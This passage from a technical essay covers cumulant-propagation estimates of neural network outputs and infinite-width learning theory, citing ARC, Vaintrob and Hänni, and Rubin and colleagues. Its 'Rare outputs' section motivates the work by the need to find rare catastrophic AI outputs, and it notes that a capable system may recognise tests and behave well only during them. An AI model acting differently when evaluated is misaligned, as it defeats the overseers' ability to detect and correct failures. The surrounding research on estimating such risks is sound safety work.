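| 3 | 1/N³ | 17 million | 256 |
| 4 | 1/N⁴ | 4.3 billion | 65,536 |

The constant factors are large in practice. In one test with K = 3, the calculation cost about as much as 5,695 runs.

For a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that their method reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to N/ε², provided that ε² is at most of order 1/N². Sampling takes N times as long, with time proportional to N²/ε². The guaranteed advantage is smaller than the table suggests, because when one order falls just short of the required accuracy, the method must use the next order. The theorem bounds the average error over random networks, so unlike the proved bounds for the modular addition layer,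 it gives no guarantee for any particular network.

### Tests on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks, using 17 billion samples per network to find the true means. With four hidden layers and a width of 256, the factorised versions were about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling, and more than 100 times at best. The advantage held for computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

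These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that nobody has seriously optimised for hardware.

Depth is a more fundamental difficulty because each layer adds to the method's error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/N)^K, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth. At K = 4, with eight hidden layers of width 256, the method did worse than sampling. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

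A public contest confirmed that depth is a problem. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, invited competitors to improve on these estimates by any method, including sampling. In the first phase, the networks had width 256 and depth 32. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, a notice from the contest platform, AIcrowd. The organisers then changed the width to 1,024 and the depth to 16 to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowered L/N from 1/8 to 1/64, the same value as in the tests with four hidden layers.

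### Rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and colleagues work, wants such estimates because some failures of an AI system may be too rare to find by sampling. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) considers a program that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. Developers could search for inputs that make catastrophic outputs likely and train the model not to produce such outputs, but to do this they need to know how likely a catastrophic output is.

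Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate it. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs. Hilton and colleagues add that a highly intelligent system may recognise a test and behave well during it, so even a huge number of test runs may not be reliable.

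To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The mean output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. This probability depends strongly on quantities that are easy to calculate from the weights, such as the input's mean. If the input is Gaussian with variance 1, the probability is 1 in 740 for a mean of 0, 1 in 32,000 for a mean of −1, and 1 in 3.5 million for a mean of −2.

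The experiments used networks of width 256 with K = 3 and gave sampling a similar budget of 5,695 runs. When the probability is below 1/5,695, sampling does worse than always answering zero, because most sets of samples contain no case and a single case makes the estimate far too high. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, about 1 in 570,000. Sampling would need more than six million runs to be as accurate. Cumulant propagation outperformed sampling and three other baselines until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

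### Training on the estimate

The estimated mean is a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient descent can use it as a loss. An estimate calculated from the weights could include the probability of a rare, dangerous event that ordinary training might never sample, and training on the estimate could then reduce that probability.

Wu and colleagues tried a simple version, called mechanistic distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The teacher had random weights and a width of 16, the student had a width of 8, and both had four hidden layers. The student learned well from the estimated loss alone, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent using a similar amount of computation per step. Wu and colleagues suggest that the estimates may get worse as training makes the student's weights less random. Both networks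 were also very narrow, and the method is weakest on narrow networks. The experiment did not test whether this kind of training prevents rare failures.

### Trained weights

The error analysis assumes that the weights are random. In the example with 256 neurons, suppose training turns all the neurons with positive weights into copies of one neuron and all those with negative weights into copies of another. The next neuron's input is then a multiple of h₁ − h₂, and the Gaussian estimate is again 17% too high, despite the width. Feature learning can produce this kind of alignment, as in the experiment where 200 neurons gathered around three directions.

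In a trained network, some high-order cumulants can therefore be too important to leave out. The Alignment Research Center hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about which ones to track, and to update this advice after every training step. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. One idea for the training steps is to describe the weights as a structured part plus a random part.

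Neyman and colleagues made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, random input weights and trained output weights. They do not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the low-order cumulants may not be the largest. Instead, they approximate the output by a polynomial in the inputs and receive its coefficients as advice. The output's cumulants are then infinite sums over these coefficients, but they can't yet evaluate those sums in general.

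Full explanations of trained networks are still limited to tiny ones. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes it more or less fully understands has 32, and ARC failed to fully understand one with 432. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC has no nontrivial example of learned structure that it fully understands. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who now leads ARC, puts its chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%.

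The programme rests on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that, for any architecture, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as sampling when given a short explanation of the weights. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but such an estimator must never rely on the assumption that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. The centre had hoped to replace this informal condition with the formal condition that the estimator is always strictly better than sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof-checking language Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, but it rules out a condition that AI systems could have used to search for estimators.

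Simpler forms of the method have already worked on trained networks. According to Wu and colleagues, Kirsten Fischer and colleagues used one in 2022 to train small models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Real images do not follow a known formula, so they started from the cumulants of each digit's images. Their implementation and error analysis focused on means and covariances. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes later work on rare outputs of small language models, in which methods that use the models' internal activations also beat simple sampling. The most accurate was importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the rare output and corrects for this when averaging.

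## How far infinite-width results hold at ordinary width

The estimates of a random network's average output improve as the network gets wider, but training can align the neurons and make the estimates less accurate. Similarly, any mechanism that theorists derive for infinitely many neurons may differ from the one a trained network with 512 neurons uses. For Bayesian training with the mean-field scaling, Vaintrob and Hänni prove that networks of infinite and moderate width can learn the same targets from a reasonable number of examples. It is harder to determine whether they also use the same mechanism, and most of the evidence comes from small experiments.

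### Reduced entropy

Vaintrob and Hänni measure the difficulty of a target by its reduced entropy. Suppose we draw all the weights of a network of width N from the Gaussian prior. The network will almost never compute the target y by chance, and under the mean-field scaling the probability shrinks roughly like exp(−sN) as N grows. The reduced entropy is the rate s:

s(y, ε) = −(1/N) log Pr[mean squared error ≤ ε], for large N

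It is the cost per neuron, in log-probability, of representing the target to accuracy ε.

Suppose every neuron has activation 1, so the output is the average of N output weights, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is 1 and we allow a squared error of 0.01, so the average must lie between 0.9 and 1.1. With 100 neurons, the average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it must be at least nine standard deviations above zero. The probability of this is about 10⁻¹⁹, and its negative natural log, divided by the number of neurons, is 0.436. With 10,000 neurons, the probability falls to about 10⁻¹⁷⁶¹, but the per-neuron value is 0.406, close to its infinite-width limit of 0.405.

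Training can still find such unlikely networks. In the mean-field limit, the noise σ² shrinks like 1/N, so the training data favour accurate networks by a factor that also grows exponentially with N. The outcome depends on how this growth rate compares with the rate at which such networks become less likely, and not on the width itself.

Every target has a finite reduced entropy, because a network with about 2^d neurons can memorise the answer to every input with d entries, each 1 or −1. The reduced entropy is therefore at most a polynomial in 2^d, but 2^d is already about 34 billion when d = 35. The useful distinction is whether the reduced entropy grows like a power of d or faster.

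### The theorem

The theorem concerns a family of targets, one for each d, such as the parity of the first half of the entries. All inputs are equally likely, and the number of layers is fixed. The following four statements are then equivalent, where "polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of d:

- An infinitely wide network learns the target from polynomially many random examples.
- A network of some polynomial width learns it from polynomially many random examples.
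- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target.
- The reduced entropy of the target is polynomial.

The third statement concerns only the existence of a small network, not data or training. For example, about 50 neurons can compute the parity of 50 entries out of 100 if each neuron switches on when the number of −1s among those entries passes its own threshold, and the output weights alternate in sign. An infinitely wide network with the mean-field scaling can therefore learn parities of this kind from polynomially many examples, whereas the lazy limit needs super-polynomially many. The theorem bounds the number of examples but not the number of training steps, so training may not reach the solution in a reasonable time.

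### Cloning a narrow network

One half of the proof shows that if a small network (the teacher) computes the target, the reduced entropy is small. It does so by copying the teacher into a much wider network.

Suppose the teacher has two neurons in each hidden layer. The weight matrix between two of these layers has the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3), and the neurons in the first of them have activations 0.5 and 0.3. Sums between hidden layers carry a factor of 1/√N, so the next layer receives

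(2·0.5 + 1·0.3)/√2 = 0.919 and (−1·0.5 + 3·0.3)/√2 = 0.283

To double the width, we make two copies of every neuron and replace each weight with a 2 × 2 block of equal weights, all divided by √2. The new matrix has the rows (2, 2, 1, 1), (2, 2, 1, 1), (−1, −1, 3, 3) and (−1, −1, 3, 3), divided by √2. The activations are now 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first two neurons of the next layer receive

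(2·0.5 + 2·0.5 + 1·0.3 + 1·0.3)/(√2·√4) = 0.919

The other two receive 0.283. So every layer of the wide network contains the teacher's values twice, and the output is unchanged because the readout takes an average. With m copies of each neuron, the blocks are m × m and the divisor is √m.

The squared weights of the matrix add up to 15 before cloning and 30 after, which is 7.5 per neuron in both cases. The Gaussian prior penalises squared weights, so the penalty per neuron does not depend on the width.

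A random draw never produces exactly these weights, so the proof only requires weights close to them. It also leaves most of the weights free, because the copies in a group have the same activation and only their total weight matters. Adding 5 to a neuron's weight from one copy and subtracting 5 from its weight from the other therefore changes nothing. Each hidden neuron in the wide network has to meet one condition per teacher neuron, which makes two in this example, however many copies there are. The input weights and the output weight add at most d + 1 further conditions per neuron.

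The copies in a group differ slightly, and each layer can amplify the differences, so the conditions must be tight. Each condition's contribution to the total grows only with the logarithm of its precision, so making a condition 100 times tighter adds about 4.6. The total per neuron is therefore polynomial in d and in the teacher's width.

### Subsampling a wide network

The other half of the proof goes from a wide network to a narrow one by keeping a random sample of the neurons. Suppose the network has one hidden layer and its output is the average of the neurons' contributions, each between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, the average over n random neurons differs from the true average by more than δ with a probability of at most 2exp(−nδ²/2) on any one input. The probability of this happening on at least one of the 2^d inputs is at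 most 2^d times that bound, so n only has to grow in proportion to d to keep it small. For d = 35, about 5,900 neurons are enough to match the infinitely wide network to within 0.1 on all 34 billion inputs with 99% probability. For d = 70, about 10,800 are enough.

Deeper networks are harder to sample because a neuron in the second hidden layer has a separate weight for each of the infinitely many neurons below it. Vaintrob and Hänni split the input to such a neuron along the eigenvectors of the kernel of the layer below. The eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so at most 1,000 of them can be 0.001 or larger. The sampled neurons keep what the network learned along the directions with these larger eigenvalues, which are called active directions.

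In the many remaining directions, which Vaintrob and Hänni call lazy, the proof replaces the trained values with new draws from the prior. This changes a neuron's average activation by at most c√λ₀, where λ₀ is the cutoff between the two kinds of direction and c measures how strongly the training error pushes on the lazy ones. They prove that c is at most polynomial when the reduced entropy is, so a low enough cutoff makes the change negligible.

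The lazy directions still have to contain noise, because noise changes a nonlinear neuron's average output. For example, if an activation function jumps from −1 to 1 at zero and the active directions supply an input of 0.5, the activation is 1. Adding Gaussian noise with variance 1 from the lazy directions lowers the average activation to 0.38.

The resulting narrow network agrees with the infinitely wide one to within δ on every input, which is stronger than having a similar average error. This agreement also explains why few examples are enough for learning. A narrow network has polynomially many weights of limited size, so with polynomially many examples the training error of every such network is close to its error on all inputs. The infinitely wide network computes nearly the same function as one of these narrow networks, so its training error is also close to its error on all inputs.

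In this construction, the narrow network's neurons are sampled from the wide one, at least in the active directions, so a mechanism confined to those directions also exists at polynomial width. The proof doesn't show that training a narrow network would produce that mechanism.

### How much the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes Bayesian training at a suitable noise level and a bounded activation function, which excludes the ReLU. It also assumes inputs spread evenly over all combinations of 1 and −1, which is very unlike natural text. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that other training methods reach the same distribution or that the constants in their bounds are practical.

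Depth is the most serious limitation. Each layer can multiply the error from the layer below by a polynomial factor, so the exponents in the bounds grow with the number of layers. For example, suppose d = 100 and each layer multiplies the error by d. The sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, so each layer multiplies the number of neurons needed by about d², or 10⁴. Two layers would need around 10⁸ neurons and five layers around 10²⁰. Both numbers are polynomial in d, but a network with 10²⁰ neurons is too large to build.

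Even for shallow networks, "polynomial" is a loose standard. A target could need d² examples at one width and d¹⁰ at another without contradicting the theorem, so we need the exponents to compare actual networks.

### Estimating the number of examples from scaling arguments

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate such exponents without solving the mean-field equations. They start from the probability that a random network already resembles the target. Let the alignment A be the overlap of the network's output with the target, scaled so that A = 1 for the target itself. Fitting n training examples with noise variance σ² can multiply the probability of any set of networks by at most exp(nk/2σ²), where k is a random network's average squared error on the examples and is usually around 1. For networks with A ≥ α to become likely, we therefore need roughly

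n ≥ −(2σ²/k) log Pr[A ≥ α]

with the probability taken before training. As with the reduced entropy, the difficulty of a target depends on how improbable it is under the prior.

The probability that a random network resembles the target is hard to calculate, so the analysis compares a few patterns that would produce the resemblance. The pattern with the lowest negative log-probability is the most likely and accounts for most of the total probability. The same pattern is expected to appear in trained networks, because training selects from the same prior.

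The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer, an S-shaped activation and the standard 1/√N scaling. The d inputs are independent Gaussians, and the target is, up to normalisation, the cubic z³ − 3z, where z = w*·x is the projection of the input onto a single direction w*. The analysis covers three patterns.

In the lazy pattern, the hidden neurons keep their random weights and only the readout produces the target. The cost is about d³, in line with the number of examples a fixed kernel needs to learn a cubic function.

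In the second pattern, every neuron's weights spread out more along w*. Raising the variance in this direction by a factor D adds a penalty of about ND, but it lowers the readout penalty to (d/D)³. The smallest total penalty, over all choices of D, is about (Nd)^(3/4).

In the third, M neurons specialise, meaning that they align with w* while the others stay random. An input weight has a prior variance of 1/d, so an overlap of 1 with w* lies √d standard deviations from zero and costs d/2. The specialised neurons must also supply an output of about 1 between them. Each needs an output weight of about 1/M, and with a prior variance of 1/N these weights cost N/(2M) in total. The sum

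Md/2 + N/(2M)

is smallest at M = √(N/d), where it equals √(Nd). For d = 40, the costs are as follows, leaving out constant factors:

| Pattern | Cost | N = 40 | N = 4,000 | N = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | d³ | 64,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| All neurons spread out | (Nd)^(3/4) | 250 | 8,000 | no gain over lazy |
| Some neurons specialise | √(Nd) | 40 | 400 | 200,000 |
| Number that specialise | √(N/d) | 1 | 10 | – |

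Specialisation is the pattern that needs the fewest examples until the width N exceeds about d⁵, or 100 million neurons here. If the width grows in proportion to d, the number of examples needed should therefore grow like d instead of d³.

Rubin and colleagues tested this on groups of 300 networks, trained with noisy gradient descent and weight decay. For networks with N = d, the number of examples needed to reach an alignment of 0.1 grew in proportion to d, as predicted. An alignment of 0.1 marks only the start of learning, so the result is weaker evidence of how many examples are needed to learn the target well. A more exact calculation, which is possible for this simple network, predicted the same proportional growth and matched the measured distribution of hidden neurons.

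The method also applies to architectures that nobody has solved exactly. For a softmax attention layer learning a cubic target, it predicts that the number of examples needed grows as the square root of the context length, whereas under the lazy pattern it would grow in proportion to the length itself. In experiments with contexts of 180 to 720 tokens, the alignment followed the square-root prediction.

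The method can only compare patterns that someone has thought of, so its estimate is too high if a pattern that would give a lower one is missing. High alignment is necessary for a small error but doesn't guarantee one, although the two occurred together in Rubin and colleagues' experiments. When the noise is very small, networks can fit the training examples without resembling the target on other inputs, which can make the bound useless. Rubin and colleagues mention that this can also happen with the mean-field scaling.

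### What changes when a network gets wider

The same experiments measure how networks of different widths compare. With d = 40 and 1,600 examples, Rubin and colleagues increased the width and counted the neurons whose overlap with w* was more than three standard deviations from zero under the prior. The average count grew in proportion to √(N/d), as predicted. (About 0.3% of random neurons would also pass this threshold, so the count is less reliable for very wide networks.)

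Under the standard scaling, a network that is 100 times wider therefore has 10 times as many specialised neurons, and their share of the layer falls to a tenth. Widening the network keeps the same kind of neuron but gradually moves the network towards the lazy limit. The same argument predicts M = N/√d for the mean-field scaling. The share of specialised neurons is then 1/√d at every width, or about 16% for d = 40, so a narrow network looks like a small sample from a wide one. Infinite-width explanations depend on this property, but the experiments on these networks used the standard scaling and did not test it.

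In networks with two hidden layers, the mechanism can change with the width N₁ of the first layer. When the first layer is narrow, the pattern with the lowest penalty is for a few of its neurons to align with w*, while every neuron in the second layer carries a small amount of the cubic target. The penalty for this pattern grows with N₁. Another pattern leaves the first layer random and has some second-layer neurons align with w*, with a penalty that doesn't depend on N₁. Widening the first layer should therefore switch the network from the first pattern to the second.

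Rubin and colleagues observed this switch in networks with d = 10 and ten neurons in the second layer. The number of specialised neurons in the first layer grew at first as the cube root of N₁. Beyond a certain width, second-layer neurons began to align with w* and the first layer became nearly random. The mechanism found in the wider networks would therefore be an incorrect description of the narrower ones, even though both learned the same target.

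Zhong and colleagues found that wider transformers needed stronger attention to learn the Clock algorithm for modular addition instead of the Pizza algorithm. In Maass Martínez and Fontbona's tests with mean-field scaling, by contrast, networks became more alike as they got wider. A mechanism found at infinite width is therefore more trustworthy when the scaling is known to keep feature learning constant as width changes, and when the mechanism has been checked at two or more finite widths.

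### Could a large model consist of small circuits?

Unlike the cases above, language models are trained on data so complex that no realistic width is effectively infinite. Vaintrob conjectures that a large model may nevertheless consist of many small circuits, for example one that copies repeated phrases and one that adds days of the week. Each circuit would be simple enough that the model's width is effectively infinite for that circuit, even though it isn't for the model as a whole.

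The circuits would still affect one another, because they share the same weights. Weight decay limits the total size of the weights, so each circuit gets only part of that total and the penalty on it is stronger than it would be alone. Vaintrob expects this to push circuits towards the mean-field limit. Many circuits together could then behave as if each had mean-field scaling, even in a model with standard scaling. This would remove one of the main differences between the theory and ordinary training.

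The sharing also reduces the number of neurons per circuit. If 100 circuits divided 10,000 neurons equally, each would have 100 neurons, and the typical sampling error would rise from 1% to 10%. Circuits may instead overlap, and then they interfere with each other.

Modular addition is the best-supported example of a single circuit that mean-field theory describes, but the networks studied perform only that task. Vaintrob does not expect the picture to be complete, since some circuits may lie between the lazy and mean-field limits. A direct test would isolate one circuit in models of several widths and compare the distribution of its neurons with the predicted one.

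### When a few neurons carry a circuit

The conjecture fails for a circuit that depends on only a few neurons, because an average over, say, three neurons is not close to an integral. Specialised neurons do not cause this problem if many of them share each task. In Yip and colleagues' modular addition network, for example, about 116 neurons shared frequency 12.

Interpretability researchers have studied what single neurons do more than how many neurons do the same thing. Many use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into more interpretable units, because they expect single neurons to mix unrelated concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that the neurons in language models' hidden layers are as sparse a set of features as these units. This supports describing a model's computation in terms of its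 neurons, but it does not show whether the averaging over neurons in infinite-width theory works. A sparse circuit uses a small part of the layer, which is a reason for caution, though a small part of a very wide layer can still be hundreds of neurons.

A small number of important neurons does not rule out every mean-field description, as Göring and colleagues' corrected theory for parities showed.

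The activation function also matters. Rubin and colleagues trained ReLU networks to classify inputs by the parity of two entries. Their theory predicts the same penalty, √(Nd), for two patterns of specialisation. Either √(N/d) neurons specialise with weights of ordinary size, or about one neuron does so with a weight of size (N/d)^(1/4). The trained networks used the second pattern, and the specialised weights grew with the width as predicted. A neuron with an S-shaped activation cannot replace many others in this way, because its activation is bounded. Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem assumes a bounded activation, so it excludes a kind of solution that ReLU networks learn.

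### Real data and ordinary training

Some critics object that infinite-width results hold for almost any data, so they cannot explain structure that appears only when the data are meaningful. This is fair for the lazy limit, where the labels never affect the hidden layer. The mean-field equations contain the inputs and labels, and different targets lead to different neurons. However, these equations only turn a description of the data into a description of the neurons, so if the data have no short description, the solution may not have one either. Modular addition has a short description because of its symmetry, but no comparable simplification is known for language as a whole.

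Ordinary training is also not Bayesian. It usually stops long before the weights settle into an equilibrium distribution, and Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that reaching equilibrium can be slow. Their method therefore predicts what a network can eventually learn from a given number of examples, but not the order or speed of learning, which they leave to future work. This difference seems to matter little for modular addition, since gradient descent and Bayesian theory lead to the same kind of waves. For tasks in which gradient descent gets stuck, the two could give very different networks.

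Simon and colleagues are optimistic about a general theory of deep learning, but they expect it to describe coarse averages and to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. Most of the networks that theorists have solved neuron by neuron are small and handcrafted, so success on them is weak evidence about large models, and failure on one of them would not be strong evidence against the theory.
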